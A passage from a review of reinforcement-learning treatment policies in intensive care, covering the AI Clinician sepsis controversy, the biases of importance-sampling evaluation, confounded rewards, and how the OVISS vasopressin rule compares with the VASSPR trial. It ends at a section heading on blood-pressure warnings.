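where $R_n$ is the total reward for patient $n$, $\pi_e$ the policy under evaluation, $\pi_b$ the doctors' policy, and $a_t$ and $s_t$ the treatment and the patient's state at step $t$. If the new policy always recommends a single treatment, one disagreement anywhere in the stay makes the whole product zero.

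Suppose doctors choose the recommended treatment 60% of the time at each step. A patient who stays for 4 steps has a 13% chance of receiving the recommended treatment at every step, and a patient who does is counted as about 8 patients. For a patient who stays for 13 steps, the chance is about 1 in 770, and a patient who matches is counted as about 770. The estimate therefore depends on a few patients, most of whom left intensive care early.

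In sepsis records from MIMIC-III, the Boston database, Gottesman and colleagues found that on average only 25 of 3,855 test patients had any weight in the evaluation of a learned policy. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

With so few patients, the basic estimate was useless and often fell many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$ keeps the estimate within range but introduces bias. With one such weighted method, never giving fluid or vasopressors appeared to be the best policy. Only patients who had received neither matched this policy, and they were less ill than the rest.

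### The AI Clinician

The best-known system judged this way is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained it on MIMIC-III, using 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at one hospital, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from a separate database covering 128 hospitals.

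For each patient, Komorowski and colleagues took 48 variables over up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis and summarised them in four-hour windows. A clustering program sorted similar windows into 750 groups, which served as the states. The treatments were the 25 combinations of five levels of fluid and five levels of vasopressor. From the records, the researchers counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each treatment. A standard algorithm can use the resulting probabilities to find the treatment in each state with the highest expected reward, which here was given for survival to 90 days.

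The researchers repeated the process 500 times with different clusterings. They estimated the value of each resulting policy by importance sampling on the fifth of the Boston data held back from training, and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its value. In the second database, the median estimated value was 84.5 for this policy and 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid than doctors gave and more vasopressor, which its patients would have been on 30% of the time instead of 17%.

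Gottesman and colleagues give a rough way to convert such values into mortality rates. If a fraction $m$ of patients die and the average stay is $T$ steps, the value is about $\gamma^T \times 100\,(1-2m)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With the AI Clinician's discount factor of 0.99 and the average stay of 14.4 steps in its Boston data, the doctors' value of 56.9 corresponds to 17% mortality, close to the 16.4% of patients in the second database who died in hospital. The AI Clinician's value of 84.5 corresponds to about 1% mortality.

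No sepsis treatment has come close to cutting deaths from 17% to 1%, so the estimate is hard to take literally. The implied death rate might be less extreme if the estimate came mostly from short stays. With stays of 3.7 steps, 84.5 corresponds to about 6% mortality, but the estimate would then be little evidence about patients who need days of treatment.

As simpler evidence, Komorowski and colleagues also reported that patients whose actual doses were closest to the AI's recommendations died least often, and that mortality rose as doses departed from the recommendations in either direction. On a graph, this makes a U with the AI's dose at the bottom. Gottesman and colleagues had drawn similar graphs for a learned policy of their own, a random policy and a policy of never treating anyone, and all three produced the U. The never-treat policy produces it because sicker patients get larger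 doses and die more often. Most dose levels are so small compared with the largest that recommending one of them looks almost the same on the graph as recommending nothing.

### The critics and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noted that in most of the 2018 paper's 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. They argued that the flaw behind this result also favoured the AI. When a very ill patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors, but it doesn't affect the AI's score if the AI would have done something different at any point. A policy can therefore score well by departing from the doctors in the hardest cases.

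Jeter and colleagues also built their own version, using 5,366 patients who had received both fluid and vasopressors. It had a high estimated value, yet for one patient it recommended no treatment during hours when MAP was below 65 mmHg.

In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the rebuilt system was a different model trained on different patients, and that one patient proves little. That patient's own doctors had tolerated a MAP of 50 for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances. They accepted that importance sampling evaluates the no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, but denied that this explained their result, since the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

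The reply is convincing about the rebuilt system but less so about importance sampling. Patients whose treatment matched a policy could be unusually healthy even if the policy doesn't resemble "no drugs", because long, complicated stays give clinicians more chances to depart from it. Settling this would require knowing how many patients accounted for most of the AI Clinician's score and how ill they were.

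Komorowski and colleagues showed that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. This limits how far the policy can depart from past practice, but 5% is a low threshold for evaluation, because a patient who matches a 5% choice counts as 20 patients, and one who matches two in a row counts as 400. They also reported that their table of probabilities, run under the doctors' policy, predicted 22.47% mortality, close to the actual 22.5%. This is a good check of how well the table reproduces what doctors did, but the claim at issue concerns treatments that doctors mostly didn't choose.

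The recommendations may also depend on arbitrary choices in preparing the data. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters, trained a policy, then repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. When policies recommend different treatments for the same patient, at most one can be the best. These models were deliberately simple, though, and the AI Clinician, which uses 750 clusters, may behave differently.

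The two sides overlapped more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, who helped write the AI Clinician paper, also helped write Gottesman and colleagues' 2018 critique and Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*.

### A wrong goal or a bad estimate

Jeter and colleagues criticized the reward as well as the evaluation. They thought a program rewarded only for survival could not learn how vasopressors relate to blood pressure, and they wanted some reward for keeping blood pressure up. Komorowski and colleagues rejected this, citing trials in which better short-term readings had not led to better survival. They added that experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good".

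A learned policy can fail in two ways, which notation from the theory of reward hacking helps to separate. Let $J_1$ be how well patients do under a policy, $J_2$ the reward it would actually earn, and $\hat J_2$ the estimate of that reward from past records. If the goal is wrong, the policy can earn a high reward without benefiting patients, so $J_2$ is high and $J_1$ is low. The cycle of rising and falling lactate would be an example. If the estimate is bad, $\hat J_2$ is high even though the policy would earn a low reward, $J_2$. This happened with the never-treat policy in Gottesman and colleagues' study, where survival was a sensible thing to reward but the method greatly overestimated how many patients would survive under that policy.

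A program can score well but treat patients poorly either because its reward function rewards the wrong thing or because the estimate of its performance is biased. These problems need different remedies. Better records can make the estimate less biased, but they don't correct the reward function. Almost all the evidence against the AI Clinician concerns the estimate. Adding a reward for blood pressure might have made its recommendations look more familiar to doctors, but it would have introduced a proxy with known faults and left the evaluation unchanged.

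Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value also tends to select one whose value is overestimated. Suppose 500 policies are equally good and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of 5 points. The policy with the highest estimate will appear about 15 points better than it is. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, with estimated survival as the proxy. Komorowski and colleagues guarded against it by choosing the policy with the highest lower confidence bound and testing it on new patients from a second database. Such a test removes the error introduced by selection, but not any bias that importance sampling has in both databases.

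Jeter and colleagues overstated the role of importance sampling when they wrote that the AI could learn to "game the system" in this way. Komorowski and colleagues used importance sampling to choose among finished policies, not to train them, so any gaming of the evaluation would have had to come from that choice.

### Four-hour windows

Before training or evaluating a policy, researchers have to convert irregularly timed hospital records into regular time steps. Most sepsis studies have followed the AI Clinician in using four-hour windows, although vasopressors act within minutes.

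Suppose a patient's MAP is 72 mmHg all morning. At 1 pm it drops to 50, a nurse starts norepinephrine, and from 1:30 the pressure holds at 70. The average from noon to 4 pm is 68. If the program pairs that average with the treatment in the same window, the record shows a doctor giving norepinephrine to a patient with a normal pressure. Jeter and colleagues warned that a program could learn from such records to do the same. The average also includes readings taken after the drug had begun to work, which nobody had when the decision was made. (The AI Clinician paper concedes a related problem, that some of its laboratory values would not have reached doctors in time.)

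The usual correction is to pair each treatment with the readings from the previous time window. In this example, the program then receives a pressure of 72, followed by norepinephrine and then a pressure of 68, as if the drug had lowered the pressure.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often dividing patient records into time windows reverses the apparent order of cause and effect. They used records of intensive care patients on insulin infusions, where a glucose reading often prompts a change of dose. The windows reversed the order of the reading and the dose change in more than 70% of such pairs, and wider windows made the problem worse. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

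Frost and colleagues tested whether dividing records into time windows harms treatment, using 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. A trained program simulated a competent doctor, adjusting insulin at irregular intervals, and its decisions became the records. The researchers then trained three kinds of learning program on the original records and on versions divided into windows. Programs trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated doctor, and up to 60% worse than programs trained on the original timings.

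Testing the policies on the records did not reveal this. Frost and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict the total reward that will follow each treatment if the policy chooses all later treatments. It can use many more patients' records than importance sampling can, because a patient's treatment need not match the policy throughout. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on the original records, but on records divided into two-hour or four-hour windows, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as the policies achieved. The test records contained the same reversals as the training records, so a policy that had learned a false pattern scored well because the test data contained that pattern too.

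The simulator makes it unusually clear that the goal was reasonable but the estimate was bad. The reward reflected the patients' glucose control, and the programs earned less reward than the evaluation had predicted.

It is less certain how far the result applies to sepsis. In the simulation, the time between decisions was random, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. Frost and colleagues also tested only programs that learn directly from records, while the AI Clinician first builds a table of how patients change. Still, the practice they criticise is widespread. Of 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare they reviewed, 43 converted their records to regular intervals.

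Shorter windows may produce better policies, depending on the training method. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on the same MIMIC-III patients, with the same reward for survival. The study paired each treatment with readings from earlier windows, and scaled the fluid levels so that, for example, 500 mL in one hour and 2 litres in four hours fell at the same level. With one of the two training methods tested, policies trained on one-hour and two-hour windows gave the best and most stable results. The other method produced a different pattern.

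"Best" here again means best according to importance sampling, which is less reliable with shorter windows. An 80-hour stay has 20 four-hour steps but 80 one-hour steps, and every step adds another ratio to the product. Sun and Tang reduced this problem by capping the largest weights and by assuming that the policy would follow the doctors' pattern a tenth of the time, which stops most weights from falling to zero. They also tested policies trained at one window length on records divided at another, so that each policy wasn't judged only on its own test set. Their results are good evidence that the choice of window changes what a program learns and how well it scores, but they can't show that patients would do better with hourly decisions.

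### Baseline severity inside the reward

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Kihun Rhee, 2026; not the Rhee who studied SEP-1) shows how an apparent improvement in stroke treatment can disappear on closer inspection. The study analysed 44,894 patients admitted from 2018 onwards, drawn from a Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients. The program chose among six combinations of drugs, mainly to prevent further clots. Its reward depended mostly on disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

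Rhee tried five families of learning algorithm and 14 reward functions, though not every combination. In a first comparison with a common reward, none of the five families showed an improvement over doctors. Rhee then tested the rewards in more depth with one algorithm:

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 |
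| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 |
| Both parts, with baseline severity removed | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 |
| The same, with baseline severity removed | −0.0004 | −0.005 to +0.004 |

Even the apparent gains were tiny. One point on the disability scale corresponds to about 0.167, so a gain of 0.0101 is about 0.06 of a point. But that gain was highly statistically significant, and it also passed a standard test of how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain it.

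To remove the effect of baseline severity, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability from information available before treatment, and rewarded only the difference between the prediction and the result. Suppose a patient with a mild stroke has a predicted disability score of 1 and ends at 1, while a patient with a severe stroke has a predicted score of 4 and ends at 3. The original reward is higher for the first patient's treatment, but the adjusted reward is higher for the second patient's, because that patient did better than predicted.

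Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding, in which the outcome used as a reward reflects how ill the patient was to begin with, as well as any effect of treatment. A program, or the method that evaluates it, can then attribute to treatment a result that came from a good prognosis. The standard test did not detect the problem because it checks for unrecorded factors, and severity was both recorded and reflected in the reward.

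Most of the evidence points to a bad estimate rather than a wrong goal, although Rhee does relate the problem to reward misspecification. A prediction made from admission data is fixed before the program does anything, so subtracting it changes a given patient's score by the same amount under every policy. As with potential-based shaping, the ranking of policies stays the same. A perfect evaluation of the same two policies would have found the same gap between program and doctors with or without the subtraction. The estimated gain at one year nevertheless fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004, most likely because the learning and evaluation models had not fully separated prognosis from treatment. The guarantees of shaping still describe what would happen if the policies were used to treat patients, but they don't protect against errors in learning from records. Rhee argues instead that the guarantees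 don't apply to a confounded reward.

Disability at three months is also a weak goal for judging these drugs, because it depends largely on the first stroke, while the drugs are mainly meant to prevent another. Rhee checked recurrent strokes directly and found no significant difference between treatments. The original three-month reward also included an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery. The adjusted version dropped both, so part of that change in the estimate may reflect a different goal rather than the adjustment itself.

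The adjustment could have hidden some real benefit, since the severity model might absorb part of a treatment's effect. Rhee puts the loss at no more than 27%, so the gain would still be only about +0.0045. The program also had little room to improve care, because over 80% of patients with an irregular heartbeat already received the recommended drugs and almost nothing in the records changed between the program's two decisions. The result doesn't rule out that learned policies could help where doctors' practice varies more, as in septic shock.

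Importance sampling did not give a useful estimate in this study, even with only two decisions per patient. The effective sample size, a measure of how many equally weighted patients would give as reliable an estimate, was 0.21% of the total. Rhee suggests a minimum of 10% and notes that the AI Clinician paper did not report its effective sample size. The program's own predictions were even less reliable, exceeding the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation by 5 to 131 times.

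### From records to doctors

In 2019 Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and called for trials with real-time data. Of the 50 studies from 2016 to 2026 in Frost and colleagues' review, only three tested their program in a prospective trial with people. Two used a simulator, and 45 relied on past records alone. *Position* (2024) calls for a comprehensive reassessment of the field and notes that the rewards differ widely between studies, so even their estimates are hard to compare.

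Research on the AI Clinician has partly shifted to how doctors would use it. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) used the model as the basis for a tool to show to intensive care staff, because a recommendation has no effect unless someone acts on it. The paper also mentions that such models might cut sepsis mortality from around 13% to around 5%, but that figure would need a trial to support it.

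*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) instead had experts score the treatment options for each case and had critical care physicians choose treatments with AI advice. The study could then compare how often physicians chose the top-scoring treatment with how often they would have chosen it by always following the advice. Expert scores avoid the problem of having only 25 matching patients, and they are available for treatments that nobody gave. But they are another proxy, because the experts learned from the same uncertain practice that the program was meant to improve.

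## When to start vasopressin: a learned rule beside a randomised trial

The timing of vasopressin in septic shock is a rare case where a learned treatment policy can be compared with a randomised trial on nearly the same question. In March 2025 a reinforcement learning study, OVISS (Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock), produced a rule that recommended the drug for far more patients than doctors gave it to, and treatment that matched the rule was associated with fewer deaths. In October 2026 researchers in Utah reported a trial of 3,959 patients in which starting vasopressin earlier did not improve survival.

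International guidelines don't set the norepinephrine dose at which doctors should add vasopressin, and some doctors add it at 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min). Patients in an earlier trial, VASST, received either norepinephrine alone or norepinephrine with vasopressin. *Timing of vasoactive agents and corticosteroid initiation in septic shock* reports that 35.4% died within 28 days with vasopressin and 39.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that among patients on less than 15 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute (0.2 µg/kg/min for someone who weighs 75 kg), 26.5% died with vasopressin and 35.7% without it. This result encouraged the idea that vasopressin works best before shock becomes severe, although the trial did not clearly show that the drug's effect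 differed between milder and more severe shock.

### The OVISS rule

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, derived their rule from the records of 3,608 patients already on norepinephrine at five California hospitals. They divided each stay into one-hour steps, for up to 120 hours. At each step the program decided only whether to start vasopressin, not what dose to give or when to stop.

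The OVISS reward was a weighted combination of one patient outcome, death in hospital, and four proxies: changes in lactate, MAP, the SOFA score and the norepinephrine dose. Raghu and colleagues had used a similar mix in 2017, but OVISS explicitly included blood pressure and drug dose.

Kalimouttou and colleagues then applied the rule to 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals and compared its advice with what doctors had done. The figures below the first row are medians at the moment of starting vasopressin:

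| | Doctors | OVISS rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol per litre) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule's median start time for vasopressin was only an hour earlier than the doctors'. The larger change is in how many patients get the drug, because the rule would raise the share treated by more than 50 percentage points.

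Kalimouttou and colleagues used importance sampling, the reweighting method behind the AI Clinician's results, and estimated that the rule's reward was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% range 15 to 52). They also recorded, for each hour, whether the doctors' decision matched the rule's, then estimated the odds of death with and without a match. To adjust for differences between patients, they gave more weight to decisions that were unusual for a patient in that condition. The odds of death were 19% lower when the decisions matched (odds ratio 0.81, range 0.73 to 0.91).

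If agreement caused that difference, a patient with a 41% risk of death, about the average in these records, would have a risk of roughly 35% under the rule, a large effect for a change in the use of one drug. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians on reading AI studies, notes that pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a relative risk of death of 0.95 (range 0.87 to 1.04), which would lower a 41% risk only to about 39%. The guide calls the OVISS benefit "above expectations, warranting caution". The gap is a reason to look closely at the analysis, but it doesn't refute OVISS, because a rule that picks the right patients and the right moment could do better than vasopressin does on average.

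### How firm the association is

The result is unlikely to be due to chance in the sampling of patients, since the range for the odds ratio stays well below 1 and the patients came from outside the hospitals that supplied the training data. It is more sensitive to the researchers' choices. The association with mortality was no longer statistically significant when they either used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps or gave each part of the reward equal weight.

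The two-hour result may only mean that the two-hour rule is a worse rule, because longer steps blur the order of measurements and treatments. The equal-weights result is more troubling because nobody knows the correct weights. Medical knowledge doesn't determine how many points of lactate equal a death, and another reasonable choice would have produced a rule with weaker evidence behind it. Still, a non-significant result doesn't show that the other rules have no benefit.

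Hidden confounding is harder to assess. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value, which is the strength an unrecorded factor would need to explain the whole association. Theirs was 1.46, so an unrecorded complication, for example, would have to be about 1.46 times as common among patients whose treatment departed from the rule, and patients who had it would have to be about 1.46 times as likely to die. By the same formula, a strength of about 1.27 would be enough to make the result non-significant. Confounding that strong is plausible in septic shock. The records did not include the source of the infection or when surgeons drained it, and either could affect both how a patient's blood pressure responds and whether the patient lives.

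The researchers also ran two checks that should find nothing if the method was sound. In one, they tested whether agreement with the rule was associated with death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. They found no association, but this is weak reassurance because sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd hours than in even ones. The check would probably find nothing even if severity had badly distorted the main result.

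The other check replaced the learned rule with a crude one that starts vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock begins. Agreement with this rule was not associated with fewer deaths (odds ratio 1.10, range 0.94 to 1.30). This is better evidence for OVISS, since it suggests that agreement with just any early rule doesn't produce an apparent benefit. It also means that giving everyone early vasopressin looked no better than usual care in the OVISS data.

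The CHEST Physician headline *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* presents the association as cause and effect, but the article also says that no randomised trial had identified an ideal strategy for starting vasopressin. Lesnick, summarising the study for other doctors, called it "interesting but not practice-changing".

### The VASSPR trial

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a trial, VASSPR, that assigned the timing of vasopressin at random. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated between two recommended strategies. The first was to add vasopressin when the total dose of other vasopressors, in norepinephrine equivalents, reached 0.1 µg/kg/min, and the second was to wait until it reached 0.4. Each patient belonged to the strategy the hospital was using when their vasopressor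 treatment began.

The University of Aberdeen's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial*, an entry in a database of trial designs, adds that the hospitals switched strategy every month and that the recommended vasopressin dose was fixed at 1.8 units an hour. Because each hospital used both strategies, differences in hospital quality should largely cancel out. Doctors knew which strategy was in force and could depart from it for any patient. The primary outcome was death from any cause within 28 days, in any location, so sending a dying patient to a hospice could not improve the result.

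The trial ran from February 2024 to July 2025. Europa Press' *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026) reports no significant differences between the two strategies over 28 days in survival, time in hospital or other measures of recovery. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) likewise reports no improvement in mortality or other outcomes. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient's shock worsens before starting an expensive drug that the patient may never need.

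Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with the early strategy. The investigators found no sign that this affected the outcomes that matter to patients, but it is the sort of harm to expect from a drug that narrows blood vessels and, unlike norepinephrine, does not strengthen the heartbeat.

### How far the trial tests the rule

VASSPR did not test the OVISS rule. Its strategies used only the dose of other vasopressors, while the OVISS rule also used the time since shock began, the SOFA score, lactate and other readings. Two patients on 0.15 µg/kg/min would get the same recommendation in VASSPR but could get different ones from the OVISS rule.

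The doses are still close enough to make the comparison informative. The rule's median starting dose of 0.20 lies between the trial's two thresholds, and the OVISS doctors' median of 0.37 is close to the higher one. The rule also treats 87% of patients, so it is not very selective. If it saves lives, much of the benefit presumably comes from giving vasopressin to more people at lower norepinephrine doses, which would also happen under VASSPR's lower threshold.

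A bigger difficulty is that the two VASSPR strategies would have led to the same treatment for many patients. Patients who never need 0.1 µg/kg/min would get no vasopressin under either strategy, and those whose dose passes 0.4 within the first hour would qualify almost at once under both. In the Pennsylvania records that OVISS used, a quarter of patients were on 0.06 or less in the first hour of shock and another quarter were on 0.45 or more. Some of the patients on low doses would have crossed a threshold later, but the strategies could have differed substantially only for patients who spent time between 0.1 and 0.4. Doctors were also free to ignore the recommendation, which would have narrowed the difference further.

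With 3,959 patients and mortality of about a third, a rough calculation gives a margin of error of around 3 percentage points, from chance alone, for the difference in mortality between the two strategies. The true margin is probably a little wider, because patients in the same hospital and month tend to have similar care. The trial should have detected a six-point benefit across all patients, the size that OVISS implies. If the strategies changed treatment for only 40% of patients, the same benefit among those patients would be 2.4 points overall, which the trial could easily have missed.

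The trial is therefore strong evidence against a large benefit from recommending vasopressin at 0.1 instead of 0.4 to every patient with septic shock. It is weaker evidence about the effect in patients whose treatment changed, and it provides little evidence about a rule that uses more information to choose among patients.

The patients may also have differed. The OVISS validation records go back as far as 2008, and other parts of sepsis care have changed since then. Hospital mortality ranged from 28% to 43% across the three databases. But VASSPR enrolled every adult with septic shock at its hospitals, so it included many of the milder cases for which VASST's results had suggested a possible benefit. Differences between the patients are a possible explanation, but nothing in the results points to them in particular.

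### Why agreement could go with survival

Confounding seems the most likely reason for at least part of the OVISS result. Patients who start vasopressin while on a low dose of norepinephrine tend to be less ill, so they would do better than late starters even if vasopressin did nothing. Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for the norepinephrine dose and lactate in each hour, but one patient may be improving while another with the same readings is getting worse. The researchers also acknowledge that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer attention from staff, which could help patients in other ways.

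Other observational studies have favoured early vasopressin. *Early vasopressin administration in septic shock* describes a meta-analysis in which patients who started it early died less often and left intensive care 1.27 days sooner than those who started late. The same confounding can affect all of these studies, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to.

*Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) examined a Spanish hospital protocol that called for vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min and not before. Among 155 patients, 30.6% of those treated according to the protocol died in hospital, compared with 52.6% of the rest. More than half of the OVISS rule's starts were at 0.20 or below, which the Spanish protocol would count as too early, yet agreement with each rule was associated with lower mortality. Nine of the 19 patients who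 got vasopressin too early by the Spanish protocol developed atrial fibrillation, compared with five of the 38 who should have received it and didn't. These numbers are very small, and de Nadal warns against interpreting them causally.

Agreement with a protocol may partly identify patients whose illness follows a familiar course, as it seemed to do with SEP-1. But agreement does not always look beneficial. In the OVISS data, agreement with three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min, was associated with higher odds of death. Those rules mostly call for the drug late or in very ill patients, so the higher odds could reflect harm from waiting or how ill the patients already were.

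The kidney results raise the same doubt. Agreement with the OVISS rule was associated with less than half the odds of needing dialysis (odds ratio 0.47). Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that vasopressin may raise the pressure that filters blood in the kidney. This is physiologically reasonable, but halving the odds would be a remarkable effect.

### A reward that vasopressin raises directly

The OVISS reward may also have favoured vasopressin, because the drug reliably raises MAP and lets nurses turn norepinephrine down, and both changes count in the reward. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System* notes that VASST and another large trial, VANISH, confirmed that vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine but did not show lower mortality overall.

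Suppose a patient has a MAP of 65 mmHg on norepinephrine at 0.12 µg/kg/min. A doctor adds vasopressin, the pressure rises to 68, and the nurse reduces norepinephrine to 0.08. The blood pressure and norepinephrine dose both look better. The circulation item of the SOFA score also drops from 4 to 3, because the standard score counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin. Three of the five parts of the reward can therefore improve because one drug has partly replaced another, even if no organ is working better.

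The reward favours a lower norepinephrine dose but ignores vasopressin, which could explain why the program recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients. This is an inference from the contents of the reward, and Kalimouttou and colleagues do not propose it. They see the lower norepinephrine dose as a possible benefit in itself, since high doses can disturb the heart's rhythm. That is a fair argument for including the dose, but the program can then replace norepinephrine with vasopressin without any penalty for the added drug.

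One of the sensitivity analyses fits this explanation, but only loosely. Kalimouttou and colleagues normally discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 for each hour of delay. When they used 0.95 instead, the odds ratio for death moved from 0.81 to 0.91 and was no longer significant. If death enters the reward only when it happens, a death three days away keeps 49% of its weight at 0.99 but only 2.5% at 0.95, so the next few hours' readings have much more influence on what the program learns. If those readings are a poor guide to survival, the association should weaken, as it did. But the ranges for the two odds ratios overlap, so the change could be due to chance.

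The main evidence against this account is that the rule also did better on the mortality part of the reward. Importance sampling estimated a gain of 29 points on that part alone (range 27 to 34), compared with 32 for MAP and 35 for norepinephrine. On these estimates, the rule did not improve readings at the expense of survival.

That gain is also estimated from past records, so it is as exposed to confounding as the total. A flawed reward can explain why a program recommends a lot of vasopressin, but not why patients treated in line with the recommendations appeared to survive more often. Either the rule really helps or the estimate is biased. The most plausible explanation for OVISS and VASSPR together is that confounding inflated the estimated benefit, and the reward may have led the rule to use more of the drug. A smaller real benefit for some patients remains possible.

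Researchers could test the reward's role without treating anyone. They could retrain the program with a reward for survival alone, or with vasopressin included in the drug dose, and see how many patients it would then treat. The proxies would be an unlikely cause if the share stayed near 87%, but the most likely one if it fell to 40%.

### A trial that could settle it

Kalimouttou and colleagues say that their rule would need randomised trials before bedside use. The most informative design would compare the OVISS rule with both usual care and a simple threshold, such as 0.2 µg/kg/min. If the rule and the threshold both did better than usual care, the benefit would come from starting vasopressin earlier. If only the rule did better, the benefit would depend on which patients received vasopressin under the rule and when.

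Such a trial should randomise patients when the strategies first give different advice. Including patients for whom every strategy gives the same advice dilutes the result, as it probably did in VASSPR, because their outcomes can't show which strategy is better. A comparison of two groups would need about 1,000 patients in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 41% to 35%. To have the same chance of detecting a fall to 39%, which is closer to the estimate from the pooled vasopressin trials, it would need about 9,400 in each.

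Hospitals can already randomise patients within their record systems. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, planned for about 300 patients, in which software in the electronic record assigns patients to early or standard vasopressin. The pilot mainly aims to show that the software's prompts lead doctors to start the drug at different norepinephrine doses in the two groups. A larger trial would need that difference in doses, and would need to count deaths and dialysis as its outcomes.

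## Automatic controllers and warnings that act on blood pressure

The AI Clinician and the OVISS rule recommend treatment, and a doctor decides whether to follow them. A closed-loop vasopressor controller changes the dose itself, and its only objective is to reach a blood pressure that a clinician has entered. A related product, the Hypotension Prediction Index, warns staff that pressure is about to fall. Researchers have tested both mainly in patients during or just after surgery, where low pressure is common and large trials have examined whether preventing it helps.

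### How a controller holds a pressure

A thin tube in an artery sends a continuous pressure reading to a computer. The software subtracts the reading from the set point (the target MAP), calculates a new infusion rate from the difference and sends it to the pump. The drug changes the pressure within minutes, and the cycle repeats. Most of the controllers in the trials build on a standard engineering formula:

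$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

Here $u$ is the infusion rate, $e$ is the gap (the set point minus the measured MAP), and the three $K$s are constants that engineers tune. The first term responds to the present gap. The second adds up past gaps, so if the pressure stays 5 mmHg too low, the infusion rate keeps rising until the gap closes. The third responds to how fast the gap is changing, which helps prevent overshoot.

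*Journal of clinical monitoring and computing end of year summary 2018* describes a test by Rinehart and colleagues of an automatic controller on 250 simulated cases. The controller kept blood pressure within 5 mmHg of a 70 mmHg target 99.5% of the time in stable conditions and 88.6% of the time in unstable ones.

Real patients have also had steadier pressure with controllers. Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, found six randomised trials with a total of 215 adults. Controllers kept patients in the target range for 34 percentage points more of the time than staff adjusting the drug by hand (95% range 20 to 47), and reduced time with low pressure by 18 points. But two of the trials defined low pressure as a MAP below 90% of the patient's usual value, so some of that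 reduction may have been at pressures well above 65 mmHg.

Neither total norepinephrine dose nor time in intensive care differed significantly. The data are compatible with anything from an 85% reduction in major complications to more than a tripling. No trial was large enough to detect an effect on patient outcomes, since the largest had 53 patients. If about 10% of surgical patients have a kidney injury, a trial would need roughly 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8%.

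Only one of the six trials concerned septic shock. In 2008 Merouani and colleagues compared a controller with doctors' decisions in 39 patients who were coming off norepinephrine. *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure* reports that shock lasted a median of 28.5 hours with the controller and 57.5 hours without it. But the trial counted shock as over when the norepinephrine stopped. A machine that lowers the dose as soon as the pressure allows will reach that point sooner, even if the patient's circulation recovers no faster. Over 28 days, patients had a median of 3 days out of intensive care with the controller and 7 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Stopping a drug the patient no longer needs is still worthwhile, and nurses are often slow to do it.

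### A warning that largely repeats the current pressure

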